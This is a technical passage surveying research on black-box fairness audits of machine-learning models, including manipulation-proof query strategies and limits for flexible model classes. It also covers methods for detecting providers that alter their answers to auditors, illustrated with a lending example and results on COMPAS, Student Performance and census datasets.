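To find the best question, the auditor has to work through the game tree, which contains every possible question, both answers to it, and all the follow-up questions. Yan and Zhang show that no efficient shortcut exists in general. Even estimating Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3·ln|H| would take more than polynomial time, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. This holds even if the auditor has enough time to list every model in the class, and listing them is already infeasible for most real classes.

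The proof relies on set cover, a well-known hard problem in which the goal is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item on a list. In an audit, each question corresponds to the set of models that the answer would rule out. The auditor wants the fewest questions that together rule out every model with a substantially different gap.

Yan and Zhang therefore propose a randomised algorithm that avoids calculating the cost:

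1. The auditor uses a learning algorithm to guess the lender's complete model from the answers so far.
2. Without contacting the lender, it builds a test set for this guess. It trains two models that agree with the guess on the current test set, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. If their gaps are more than 2ε apart, it adds applicants on whom at least one of the two disagrees with the guess, and repeats the step.
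3. It submits the finished test set to the lender. If all the answers match the guess, every model that fits them has nearly the same gap, and the auditor reports the midpoint.
4. If any answer differs, the learning algorithm has made a mistake. It uses the answers to make a new guess, and the auditor starts again.

The procedure ends because a suitable learning algorithm can make only a limited number of mistakes, M. One such algorithm predicts each decision by a majority vote of the models still possible. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so M is at most log₂|H|.

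In the cut-off example, the auditor might first guess that the lender approves the top 512 applicants. The smallest test set that identifies this cut-off is the pair ranked 512 and 513. If the lender approves the first and refuses the second, the guess is right. Otherwise, the answers rule out at least half of the possible cut-offs. An auditor that always found the smallest test set would need roughly twenty queries at worst, compared with ten for the optimal strategy.

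This algorithm is "oracle-efficient", meaning that it runs quickly if the auditor has two tools, which theorists call oracles. One is the learning algorithm, and the other is a training method that can find the model in H that best fits some examples while matching others exactly. The table compares the limits on the number of queries, leaving out constant factors. |X| is the number of possible applicants, and δ is the permitted chance that the randomised algorithm exceeds its limit.

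| Method | Queries for a manipulation-proof estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | ln\|H\| / ε² | Many queries when ε is small or H is large |
| Learning the model (CAL) | θ·ln\|H\|·ln(1/ε) | θ can be very large |
| Optimal deterministic | Cost(H) | The auditor cannot calculate the best questions |
| Oracle-efficient | Cost(H)·M·ln(\|H\|M/δ)·ln\|X\| | The auditor must train many models |

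The 2024 summary by Godinot and colleagues omits the factor M, so it gives a lower figure for the oracle-efficient algorithm. The full limit is loose for small problems. With 1,024 cut-offs, 1,023 applicants and δ = 0.05, the factors multiplying Cost(H) come to about 850, so the limit far exceeds the number of applicants. The limit is more informative for large classes, where it shows that these factors grow only logarithmically for a feasible algorithm.

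Yan and Zhang tested their algorithm on logistic regression, a simple linear model, using two datasets common in fairness research: COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and Student Performance (school results). With budgets of 20 to 120 queries, their algorithm always left a smaller diameter than CAL or random sampling. CAL usually did at least as well as random sampling.

In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) compared auditing methods on nine combinations of dataset and model type. They could run Yan and Zhang's algorithms on only one, logistic regression on COMPAS, because the algorithms needed a finite version space and only that case had one.

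The advantage may also be small in the cases where the algorithm is practical. Godinot and colleagues found that random audits covering 10% of a dataset already left a very low average diameter for linear models, both on COMPAS and on a larger dataset of incomes. At about 617 queries for COMPAS, these audits were larger than Yan and Zhang's, so careful selection may still help an auditor with a small budget.

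### The price of the stronger guarantee

The smallest manipulation-proof audit needs at least as many queries as the smallest accurate one, because every manipulation-proof estimate is also accurate. Yan and Zhang show that it can need far more. In their example, one group has a single member, whom every model refuses. The other has n members, and the lender's model can approve any combination of them. The auditor accepts an error of up to 0.25.

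By Hoeffding's inequality, a random sample of 24 people from the larger group gives an accurate enough estimate with 90% confidence, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. To make the estimate manipulation-proof, the auditor has to limit what the lender could do with the people the auditor did not query. In a group of a million, this requires querying at least half a million people.

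The difference comes from the model class. With cut-offs, five chosen queries gave a manipulation-proof estimate with an error of 0.05, while a random sample needs far more queries just to be accurate. Knowing that the lender uses a cut-off helps the auditor more than thousands of extra answers would.

Papers use different stopping rules, which affects how their results compare. Yan and Zhang stop the audit when the diameter is at most 2ε, which puts every remaining model within ε of the midpoint. The lender could still change the gap by up to 2ε by switching between remaining models. Godinot and colleagues require a diameter below ε, so any switch changes the gap by less than ε. Yan and Zhang also use ε rather than 2ε in their single-member group example.

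The stricter rule, a diameter of at most ε, increases the number of queries needed to audit a million people from 500,000 to 750,000. In the cut-off example it adds only one query, because each well-chosen query halves the range.

### What if the auditor is wrong about the class?

The ten answers in the cut-off example show how much the guarantee depends on the hypothesis class. The lender approved only four of the ten applicants, those ranked 256, 288, 296 and 300. If it can in fact use any rule, it can refuse the other 296 people in the top 300 and still give the auditor the same ten answers, which fit a cut-off perfectly.

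An auditor can sometimes discover that the lender has declared the wrong class. If the lender approves the applicant ranked 400 and refuses the one ranked 200, it isn't using a simple cut-off. But the auditor can't prove that the lender is using one without querying the whole population. Short of that, the auditor needs something besides the answers, such as access to the code or a legal duty on the lender to describe its system truthfully.

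Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows nothing about the class has to allow for every possible combination of decisions. They conclude that chosen queries can beat random ones only if the auditor knows something about the class. They also prove that even an auditor with this knowledge gains nothing by choosing queries when the class is flexible enough to produce any combination. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat a known class as one example of an auditor's prior, the set of models the auditor can reasonably expect. But Godinot and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a prior can expose manipulated answers only if the provider doesn't know exactly what it is.

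Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu object that an auditor with only API access rarely knows what kind of model they are querying. Their method expresses the model's decisions as a weighted combination of simple patterns, known as a Fourier expansion, and estimates only the weights that matter for the audited property. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model it is.

They also propose a different definition of manipulation-proofness. Yan and Zhang's version space leaves out models that disagree with the audited one on some recorded answers but are just as fair. Under the new definition, the auditor must produce a very large set of models whose gaps are all close to one another. The set helps a lender looking for acceptable replacements, but it protects the auditor only if the lender chooses from it. A lender free to use any model consistent with its old answers may choose one outside the set.

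The guarantee also depends on the population of applicants. In the example where the two groups alternated in the ranking, the auditor could certify the gap without learning the cut-off. If the groups do not alternate among next month's applicants, the same model could have a large gap. An auditor that learned the cut-off can recalculate the gap for the new applicants, but one that certified only the gap has to audit again.

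### What if the provider has to change its answers?

Requiring recorded answers to stay the same can prevent honest updates. After the ten-query audit, a lender that approved the top 301 applicants instead of the top 300 would contradict its answer about rank 301, even though the gap would change by less than 0.002. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu call Yan and Zhang's condition "overly restrictive" for this reason. They argue that the audit set is about as large as the one needed to reconstruct the model, so a lender that keeps all its answers the same ends up with essentially the same model.

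This is a fair criticism of audits that learn the whole model, as the ten-query audit does. It applies less to the definition, which requires the queries to pin down only the gap. After the five-query audit, the lender could still choose among 32 cut-offs, and in the alternating example it could choose any of the 1,024.

Ajarra and Basu propose replacing fixed answers with a list of approved alternatives, drawn from the class of models the lender intends to move to. In their weak audit, the auditor finds one model in this class with the same gap as the current model, and in their strong audit it finds all of them. The number of labelled examples needed for a weak audit grows with the SP dimension, which counts only differences in how models treat the two groups. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn. The lender can then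 change individual decisions freely, but the auditor has to verify that it adopted an approved model, and can no longer do this by repeating the old questions.

Audits that learn the model also disadvantage an honest lender by revealing its trade secrets. The ten queries fully reveal the lender's cut-off. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes asking about people in pairs, one from each group. The lender reports only the difference between the two decisions. An answer of +1 means it approved only the first person, −1 means it approved only the second, and 0 means it approved both or refused both, without revealing which. Yan and Zhang had suggested looking for algorithms based on disagreement about fairness rather than about individual decisions. Ajarra and Basu give upper and lower limits on the number of paired queries needed,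 and these limits nearly match in some cases.

They also drop the assumption that every answer during the audit is truthful. In their model, the lender may falsify an answer after seeing the question and everything that came before, but it does so with probability at most p on each query, where p is below one half. For each planned question, the auditor asks about many similar pairs and takes the most common answer. Similar pairs don't always have the same true answer, which adds another source of error, and the method works only if the combined error rate β is below one half.

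The repetition adds many queries to the audit. For an audit of 100 planned questions and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires 67 repetitions of each question when β is 0.25 and 415 when β is 0.40. Repetition might catch a lender that falsifies its answers only occasionally. But if the lender recognises the auditor, it can falsify as many answers as it needs to, and the limit on p no longer holds.

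## Mathematical results: why flexible models escape any limited set of queries

A cut-off is easy to determine because each answer reveals the decisions on many other applicants. But many companies use far more flexible models. A deep decision tree or a large neural network can reproduce almost any list of decisions, even one with no pattern. In 2024 Godinot and colleagues showed that a limited number of queries can guarantee very little about such a model after the audit.

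### Why choosing the queries stops helping

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, and its model can produce any combination of decisions about them. The auditor queries 50 people in each group and finds 30 approvals in group A and 25 in group B, so the gap in approval rates in the sample is 0.10. The lender must keep these 100 decisions but can change any of the other 900.

| Group | Approval rate if the lender refuses all the others | Approval rate if it approves all the others |
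|---|---|---|
| A | 30/500 = 0.06 | 480/500 = 0.96 |
| B | 25/500 = 0.05 | 475/500 = 0.95 |

The gap can therefore be anywhere from 0.06 − 0.95 = −0.89 to 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91. The diameter is 1.8, compared with at most 2 if the auditor had made no queries.

The theorem of Godinot and colleagues gives this result for any audit set:

diameter = 2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

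The auditor did not query 0.9 of each group, so each group's approval rate can vary by 0.9. The two rates can move in opposite directions, so the first rate minus the second can vary by 1.8.

The formula includes neither the lender's answers nor the identities of the people in the audit set, so any other 50 people from each group would also have left a diameter of 1.8. The auditor gains nothing by looking for revealing cases, or by using each answer to choose the next question, because an answer about one person gives no information about anyone else. Godinot and colleagues call the theorem "No need to aim".

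The auditor's one remaining useful choice is how to divide the queries between the groups. If group A had 100 members and group B had 900, then 100 queries divided in proportion to group size would leave a diameter of 1.8. Using all 100 on group A would fix that group's approval rate completely and reduce the diameter to 1, but the auditor would then know nothing about how the lender currently treats group B.

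To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, the auditor must reduce the diameter to 0.10, which means querying 95% of each group. In a larger population, the same number of queries leaves a larger diameter. For example, 7,012 queries are enough to estimate the current gap accurately, however flexible the model, but they would leave a diameter of 1.986 among a million applicants split equally between the groups.

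### Between a cut-off and complete freedom

Most models have some limit on what they can reproduce. To see how much such a limit helps an auditor, Godinot and colleagues analysed an artificial class of models that they call dictionaries. In the lender's case, a dictionary is a list of at most m people to approve, and the lender refuses everyone else.

Each approval that the auditor finds uses up one place on the list. If m′ places remain after the audit, the diameter is:

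min(unaudited people in A, m′) / size of A + min(unaudited people in B, m′) / size of B

Suppose group A has 300 members, group B has 700, and the lender's list has room for 100 names and is full. If the auditor queries exactly the 100 people on the list, the auditor knows that the lender refuses everyone else, so the diameter is zero. A random sample of 100 people would include about ten who are on the list, leaving 90 places unaccounted for and a diameter of 90/300 + 90/700, or about 0.43. The choice of queries matters a great deal here, but an auditor who doesn't know the names has no obvious way to find them.

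Now suppose the list can hold 800 names, and the auditor queries 30 people in group A and 70 in group B. At least 700 places remain, more than the number of unaudited people in either group, so the limit on the list no longer constrains the lender. The diameter is 1.8 whichever people the auditor chose. In a simulation with groups of this size and 100 queries, Godinot and colleagues found no difference between the best audit set and a random one once the list could hold more than 70% of the population.

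### Models that memorise and still generalise

A dictionary only stores past decisions, so it can't judge new applicants. Large models can often memorise their training data, including examples with random labels, and still make good predictions about new cases. Researchers call this benign overfitting. A lender that wanted to switch models after an audit could train the new model to memorise the audited decisions and behave differently for all other applicants.

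Godinot and colleagues extend their theorem to such models. They assume that, outside the audit set, the class can approve the members of either group and refuse those of the other with an error rate e. When e is zero, the diameter is the same as with complete freedom.

For larger error rates, the published lower limit is zero or negative if the auditor queries equal shares of both groups, so it is uninformative. Counting the errors directly shows that, for two groups of equal size with a share u of each left unaudited, the diameter is at least 2u(1 − 2e). In the example with 50 queries per group, an error rate of 5% means 45 wrong decisions among the 900 unaudited applicants. Each moves the gap by 1/500, so the diameter is still at least 1.62.

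This depends on how well the model can tell the groups apart. That is easy if the application form records the applicant's sex, and fairly easy if other answers reveal it. If the form contains no clues, e is close to 0.5 and the limit falls to zero. The assumption is also only about predicting group membership, so it doesn't follow that a lender could move the gap to either extreme and still predict accurately who will repay.

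### Experiments on three datasets

To see how ordinary models compare with this theory, Godinot and colleagues ran simulated audits on three datasets: Student Performance (395 pupils), COMPAS (6,172 defendants) and Adult Income (22,268 people). They used linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They tried 500 settings in all, such as different maximum tree depths, and treated each as a separate hypothesis class.

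For each class of models, they measured capacity and manipulability. Capacity is how well the class can fit arbitrary data. To measure it, they assigned random labels to the people in the dataset and checked how closely the best model in the class could reproduce them. A class that can fit any labels scores 1, and a class that does no better than guessing scores 0. Manipulability is the diameter left by a random audit of 10% of the dataset, averaged over 15 audits. To estimate it, they used standard training software to search for the models with the largest and smallest gaps that still matched the audited answers.

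On all three datasets, classes with more capacity were more manipulable. On Student Performance and Adult Income, the tree-based classes with the most capacity could fit any labels, and the diameter rose almost to its maximum. Perceptrons and linear models had very low diameters on the two larger datasets, but on Student Performance even these simple models were hard to audit. A 10% audit of that dataset uses only about 40 queries, and Godinot's thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, lists 43 features for each pupil. A linear model with that many features can usually match any 40 answers and still have room to vary.

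The effect was much weaker on COMPAS, where no class scored above 0.2 for capacity, probably because many defendants have identical records. A deep decision tree can separate any two people whose records differ, but like any model, it must give identical records the same decision. An answer about one defendant therefore settles the decision for everyone with the same record, which limits the provider even if its model is very flexible.

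Between the extremes, the diameter varied considerably among random audit sets of the same size. Some sets constrained the provider much better than others, so an auditor who could identify them would have an advantage.

### How much a provider can always widen the gap

The diameter covers every gap the provider could reach, in either direction. Verma and colleagues ask by how much a provider can widen the gap even if the auditor picks the best possible audit set. They assume, as in the theorem, that the provider can use any combination of decisions. In August 2026 they proved that the increase is at least:

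(N − B) / s_max

or zero if B is larger than N. B is the number of people the auditor can query, and s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of decisions the provider would want to reverse, which are the refusals in the group it favours and the approvals in the other group.

If a lender approves half of the applicants in each of two groups of 500, the gap in approval rates is zero. To favour group A, the lender would reverse 250 refusals in group A and 250 approvals in group B, so N is 500. Without an audit, it could reverse them all and reach a gap of 1. With 100 queries, the auditor can protect at most 100 of these decisions. The lender reverses the other 400, each of which moves the gap by 1/500, and reaches a gap of (500 − 100)/500 = 0.8.

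The gap can reach the same size if the lender starts out less fair. With an initial gap of 0.10 in favour of group A, N falls to 450 and the possible increase falls to 0.70, so the gap can reach 0.8.

The true worst case is higher, because this calculation only considers changes that favour group A. If the auditor uses all 100 queries to protect those decisions, the lender can approve everyone in group B and refuse everyone in group A. The possible gaps then run from −1 to 0.8, a diameter of 1.8, as the theorem of Godinot and colleagues requires. The auditor does best by guarding equally against both directions, which limits the gap to 0.9 either way. A random sample with equal numbers from each group does roughly as well. Verma and colleagues describe their bound as exact for groups of equal size, but it is exact only if the lender cannot reverse the direction of the disparity.

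An audit set chosen to protect these decisions would also misrepresent the lender's current behaviour. It would contain only refusals from group A and approvals from group B, giving a sample gap of −1 for a lender whose true gap is zero. Verma and colleagues therefore consider a second auditor, whose sample must reproduce the true gap within a set tolerance. With equal numbers from each group and a tolerance of 0.05, the minimum increase in the example rises from 0.8 to 0.895, because the auditor has to use part of its audit set on people whose decisions the lender did not want to change.

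### Why chosen audit sets can still beat random ones

Verma and colleagues also compared chosen and random audit sets in experiments on Student Performance, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. Their method picks people close to the model's decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal. For neural networks, it picks the people the model is least confident about. It then replaces some of them until the gap in the sample is close enough to the true gap. For each audit set, the researchers searched for the most biased model that still gave the same answers.

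On Student Performance, the chosen query sets consistently left the provider less room to adapt than random sets did, and the difference was larger for neural networks than for logistic regression. On COMPAS, the experiments covered only logistic regression. There, the provider could achieve very little once the auditor had more than about 50 queries, and choosing the queries carefully helped only slightly.

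These results are compatible with the theorem, because logistic regression and a small neural network cannot produce every combination of decisions. Logistic regression adds up an applicant's features with fixed weights and approves everyone whose total is high enough. If the decisions on applicants just above and below the cut-off have to stay the same, the boundary between approval and rejection can hardly move, so decisions on applicants further from it can hardly change either. The measured increases were well below those the formula predicts for a provider with complete freedom.

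The comparison gives the auditor information it would not normally have. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers doesn't know how close each applicant is to the boundary, and can't check whether the sample gap is close to the true gap, since the true gap is what the audit is meant to find. Verma and colleagues present the method as an illustration of their theory, not as a new audit procedure. The experiments show that good audit sets exist for restricted models, but an auditor still needs a way to find them.

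### Updates that preserve the audited property

Honest lenders also move to more flexible models. Ajarra and Basu, who study such updates, use the term "prospect class" for the set of approved replacements, which have nearly the same gap as the audited model. The name distinguishes this set from a Rashomon set, whose models are about equally accurate. A lender looking for a replacement would want a model in both sets.

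An example with three applicants shows how to calculate the SP dimension, which determines how many labelled examples the auditor needs. One applicant is in group A and two are in group B, and the lender can use any straight line to separate approvals from refusals on a chart of two features. It can then produce all eight combinations of decisions. But approving only one member of group B gives the same gap whichever of the two it is, and this remains true if the lender also approves the member of group A. Approving everyone gives the same gap as approving no one. This leaves five distinct cases, so the SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3, compared with a VC dimension of 3.

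The saving disappears for the most flexible models. For a class that can produce any combination of decisions about 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, the formula gives an SP dimension almost exactly equal to the VC dimension of 1,000. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension, so the auditor needs far more when the lender moves to a flexible class. Ajarra and Basu also prove that no finite number of examples is enough if the new class has an infinite VC dimension. Real models have a finite number of parameters, so in practice the obstacle is the large number of examples needed.

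Four tests of the method on the COMPAS and Student Performance datasets replaced a logistic regression model with either a neural network or a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each test sampled a limited number of candidate replacements because it was not possible to examine them all. At most 12.5% of the candidates in any test preserved the original gap, and in one test none did. An honest lender that updates its model without checking fairness is therefore quite likely to change the gap by accident.

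The method's reported accuracy is less clear. The paper states that errors in the estimated gap stay below a tolerance of 0.005, but its summary for a budget of 1,000 examples lists errors of 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on Student Performance.

The method also relies on the lender's honesty, because the lender supplies the labelled examples and is supposed to draw them at random. A dishonest lender could supply flattering examples instead.

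### How far the worst case applies to a real lender

A lender that wants its loans repaid is unlikely to come close to the worst case. In the example with two groups of 500, it would have to reverse 450 of its 1,000 decisions to move from a gap of zero to 0.9. Suppose the original model was right about 80% of applicants, and the lender reversed the same share of right and wrong decisions. Its accuracy would fall to 53%, only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

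Smaller changes reduce accuracy much less. A lender that passes the audit with a gap of 0.05 can widen it to 0.15 by reversing 50 decisions. On the same assumptions, its accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Accuracy may even rise if the lender had made the audited model less accurate in order to pass. An audit of 100 people leaves 900 other decisions that the lender could reverse, so it barely limits the lender's choice. We should therefore expect less unfairness than the diameter of 1.8 suggests, but an increase of 0.10 is still large enough to turn a pass into a clear failure.

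Godinot and colleagues tried to measure how much accuracy a provider loses by evading an audit. Within each family of models, they compared the best model in the most accurate class with the best model in the most manipulable class. The two models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, except for decision trees and linear models on the Student Performance dataset. They concluded that a provider can evade an audit with little loss of accuracy. However, they compared the most accurate model in each class, not the unfair model that the provider would eventually use. The result shows that a provider loses little accuracy by adopting a flexible class, but not how much it would lose by using that flexibility to evade an audit.

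In the same experiments, the classes that predicted best on new data for COMPAS and Adult Income had fairly low capacity and a diameter close to zero. A lender that chose its model for accuracy alone would therefore have been easy to audit. For data of this kind, a regulator could require a simple class of models without asking providers to give up much accuracy, although it would still have to check that they complied. The results on Student Performance were more mixed, probably because the dataset is so small.

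It is less certain how these results carry over to other systems. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions about a fixed list of people. Godinot's thesis acknowledges that its results concern binary classifiers and a single measure that is easy to manipulate. It suggests that the methods could extend to language models, because evaluators often reduce a model's text to right and wrong answers. A language model can be asked a practically unlimited number of questions, so the share an auditor can ask is close to zero. But a provider that changed its model's answers to many unasked questions would risk making the model perform worse.

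Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send queries, even if they know the model class. The thesis adds that access to data, such as the provider's training data or independently labelled examples, is necessary for a robust audit but not sufficient.

The theorem limits what one set of recorded answers can guarantee, but the auditor can ask new questions later, and a provider that has switched models must answer them with the new one. Verma and colleagues list repeated audits and monitoring after deployment among the ways to reduce opportunities for manipulation. A new random sample would measure the new model's gap as accurately as the first sample measured the old model's, as long as the provider does not recognise the auditor. Alternatively, requiring the provider to commit to one model and prove that each later decision came from it would prevent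 the switch, however flexible the model.

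## Simulated audits: checking answers against knowledge the provider lacks

Repeated audits and carefully chosen questions don't help if the provider recognises the auditor and gives it special answers. In 2025 Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested a possible defence in simulated audits. The auditor never sees the model that serves users, but can check whether the answers it receives are plausible. A provider that alters decisions to close a gap between two groups will usually get some wrong, and an auditor who knows the right answers can count the errors.

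### Fair answers and plausible answers

The auditor applies two tests to the same answers. The fairness test checks the demographic parity gap, which must be zero in the theory and within a tolerance in practice. The honesty test checks whether the answers could come from a model in the auditor's prior, the set of models it would reasonably expect for this task. The provider passes when the model that produced the answers is both fair and in the prior.

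Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the prior contains the provider's real model, so that an honest provider never looks dishonest. They also assume that it contains at least one fair model. Otherwise no plausible answers could pass the fairness test, and the auditor could fail the provider without asking anything.

If the provider knows the prior, it can always pass. The proof takes only a few lines:

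1. The provider knows F, because it knows which fairness standard the auditor uses.
2. If it also knows P, it can work out which models belong to both sets.
3. By assumption, there is at least one such model.
4. The provider gives the auditor that model's answers and passes both tests.

The provider does not use its real model in steps 2 to 4, so that model can be as unfair as the provider likes. Asking more questions does not help the auditor.

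For example, suppose a regulator tests the lender on a public file of past applicants that records who repaid. The lender can look up the women it wrongly refused and report them as approved. This narrows the gap and makes its answers more accurate, so the manipulated answers score better than the honest ones on both tests. A public file might still expose a careless provider, and in a conference summary, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues advise regulators not to rely "(only)" on public priors.

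### A private file of labelled cases

The auditor can instead collect a private dataset of cases with known answers. In the lender's case, this might be a file of applicants whose later repayments the auditor knows. The auditor submits the applications without the outcomes, then calculates the share of the lender's decisions that disagree with them. If this error rate is below a threshold, τ, the answers count as plausible:

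P = {all models whose error rate on the auditor's file is below τ}

The provider doesn't know the outcomes in the file, so it cannot search for answers that are certain to pass. But it trained its own model on similar data, so it can assume the model is plausible. Its best strategy is therefore to make its answers fair while changing as few of them as possible.

Suppose the file contains 200 men and 200 women, and the lender's real model approves 124 men and 104 women, a gap of 0.10. The model is wrong about 60 of the 400 applicants, or 15%. To close the gap completely, the lender reports 20 refusals of women as approvals. If it picks them at random and 15% of its refusals were wrong, 17 correct answers become wrong and three wrong answers become correct. Errors rise to 74, or 18.5%. The auditor would catch the lender with an error threshold of 16% but not with one of 20%.

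The lender can do better by picking the women it was least sure about. If its model was wrong about nearly half of them, the 20 changes add almost no errors on balance, so the lender can "hide in the noise", as a conference poster by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues puts it.

A dishonest provider can do this with existing methods. Researchers have developed many ways to make an unfair model fair with as little loss of accuracy as possible, and the provider can use one of them just for its answers to the auditor.

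### How likely the auditor is to notice

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the chance of detection geometrically. They treat a set of n answers as a point in n-dimensional space. The plausible answers form a ball centred on the true labels, with radius τ, here measured as a distance. The fair answers form a flat surface at a distance δ from the centre, where δ depends on the size of the gap in the true labels. The provider replaces its real answers with the nearest point on this surface, and the auditor detects the change if that point lies outside the ball.

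The result depends on where in the ball the provider's real model lies. The auditor doesn't know this, so the theorem assumes that every position is equally likely. The chance of detection is then:

P(detection) = 1 − (1/Wₙ)·[∫ sinⁿ(θ) dθ + (δ/τ)·(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2)]

The integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and Wₙ is the same integral from 0 to π/2. This formula corrects a sign error in the published theorem, which has a minus before the last term where the volumes in the paper's proof give a plus. With three questions and δ equal to half of τ, the published version gives an impossible probability of 1.25, and the corrected one gives 0.125. The same error invalidates the paper's lower limit on the detection rate. With two questions and the same ratio, that limit is 55%, but the true rate is about 6%.

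The error doesn't affect the two extreme cases. If δ equals τ, the fair surface only touches the ball, and the auditor is certain to detect a manipulation. If δ is zero, the true labels are already fair, so a provider can remove its model's bias from its answers without moving them further from the truth, and the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation.

The method therefore fails in what may be the clearest case of discrimination, when equal shares of men and women would repay but the lender approves more men. It works best when the true repayment rates differ widely, because the lender then has to misjudge many people to report equal approval rates. But it is also more debatable then whether the lender should approve equal shares.

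If true repayment rates differ by about 0.09 and the auditor tolerates an error rate of 20%, δ is about a tenth of τ. The formula then gives a 20% chance of detection with 100 questions and a 98% chance with 1,000.

Much of this improvement comes from the assumption that every position in the ball is equally likely. In 1,000 dimensions, more than 99.9% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius, so the assumption places almost every provider at the edge of what the auditor finds plausible, where a small change is enough to expose it. A real lender with an accurate model would have more room to alter its answers. The provider in this geometry can also change every answer by a tiny amount, which is impossible when each answer is a yes or a no. The formula shows what detection depends on, but an auditor should not rely on the percentages.

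### How much unfairness providers could hide

The experiments don't depend on the uniform assumption. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used two datasets:

- **ACSEmployment** contains US census data. The models predicted whether people in Minnesota aged 16 to 90 had a job in 2018, and the auditor compared people recorded as "white alone" with everyone else. The researchers trained a logistic regression model and a set of gradient-boosted trees.
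- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities. A small neural network called LeNet predicted attributes such as whether the person was smiling, and the auditor compared men with women.

The simulated providers altered their answers with four existing fairness methods. One sets different cut-offs for the two groups, and another reverses the model's least certain decisions. The researchers measured concealable unfairness, the difference between the gap in the honest answers and the gap in the altered ones.

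Without a limit on errors, providers could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was usually almost all of the original model's unfairness. The researchers then set a maximum error rate and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions, looking for the largest gap a provider could hide while staying below that limit.

As the audit grew, the unfairness a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of the four plotted cases, the prediction of smiles. A photograph usually shows clearly whether someone is smiling, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other three cases, which included both employment models, providers could still hide some unfairness from the largest audits. Employment is much harder to predict from a census record, so the auditor has to tolerate many honest errors, and a provider can hide some dishonest answers among them.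 Lending is probably closer to employment than to smiles, because even a good lender often misjudges who will repay.

### Missed manipulation and false accusations

The study doesn't measure how often the auditor would accuse an honest provider, because it assumes that an honest model always meets the threshold. The experiments don't guarantee this, because the researchers set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for each task. An honest provider with a slightly worse model would exceed this threshold and look dishonest. A more lenient threshold would protect such providers, but it would also let dishonest ones hide more.

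The example with 400 applicants shows that this trade-off can be steep. Suppose each of the lender's decisions independently has a 15% chance of being wrong, and a dishonest lender alters 20 refusals at random.

| Error threshold | Chance of accusing an honest lender | Chance of catching the dishonest lender |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 31% | 93% |
| 18% | 6% | 63% |
| 20% | Under 1% | 22% |

With ten times as many applicants and alterations, an auditor using a threshold of 16.75% would misjudge either lender only about once in 1,000 audits. But the auditor could choose this threshold only if it knew in advance that an honest lender is wrong 15% of the time. In the experiments, the error rates of honest models ranged from about 10% to about 20%, depending on the dataset and the type of model. A larger audit measures a provider's error rate more precisely, but it doesn't reveal what the rate would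 have been without manipulation.

A provider that has made its model fair is at particular risk of being wrongly accused of deception. It may have used the same method as a dishonest provider, but for all its users instead of only for the auditor. The two providers could then give the auditor identical answers, and no error-rate threshold could separate them. A high error rate therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't prove deception.

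### Where the true answers come from

It can be hard to get true labels that the provider lacks. The lender has its own customers' repayment records, so a file of those customers is not private. Nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The auditor could use records from other lenders that approved similar people, but those lenders may have had different customers or charged different interest rates. Reusing a file is also risky, because the provider sees all the applications during the first audit and may learn the outcomes before the next one.

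The labels also have to match what the provider's model is meant to do. The lecture slides *antagonistic audits* give two examples of systems with commercial goals: YouTube's recommender maximises the time each user spends watching, and Facebook's advertising system predicts which ads people will click. If an auditor labelled videos by how informative they were, an honest recommender could appear to make many errors. Those errors would come from YouTube's different goal rather than from falsified answers.

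### Comparing the official interface with what users see

An auditor doesn't need true labels if it can find out what the provider tells ordinary users. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, an earlier version of their paper on imperfect sources, analysed an auditor with two sources of data. One is an official API, which is convenient but can be manipulated by the provider. The other is the public website, where the auditor poses as a user or scrapes the pages (collects them automatically with a program). They assume the provider cannot recognise these visits.

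The auditor also needs a rule that connects the two sources, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call a proxy. A perfect proxy lets the auditor work out from the website exactly what the API should return. If the proxy is poor, the auditor learns nothing from the website about the API's answers, so the provider can falsify those answers without risk.

This is awkward for regulators who demand special audit APIs. An auditor can verify every answer from the API only if it can also calculate those answers from the website, in which case it doesn't need the API. Partial knowledge may still be enough for a verdict. For example, the website data might narrow the possible API answers to two, both of which mean that the provider has broken the rules.

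The API can still save a lot of work, so the auditor may prefer to use it for most questions and check a sample of its answers against the website. The 2023 study simulated this for a video platform with 1,000 creators. A third of them earned $0.10 per view and the rest earned $0.01. The rule required a more popular creator to earn more than a less popular one in over 80% of comparisons. The true figure was 77.6%, so the platform broke the rule, but it could appear to comply by having the API understate the earnings of 20% of the better-paid creators.

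With about 200 queries, the auditor could estimate compliance to within 10% and still have a 96% chance of finding at least one false answer. It used 46% of its budget on the API alone and the rest on checks against the website. About one creator in 15 had a false record, so an auditor who picks creators at random needs to check about 47 for the same chance of finding one. A single check may require looking up all of a creator's videos to confirm their total views and earnings.

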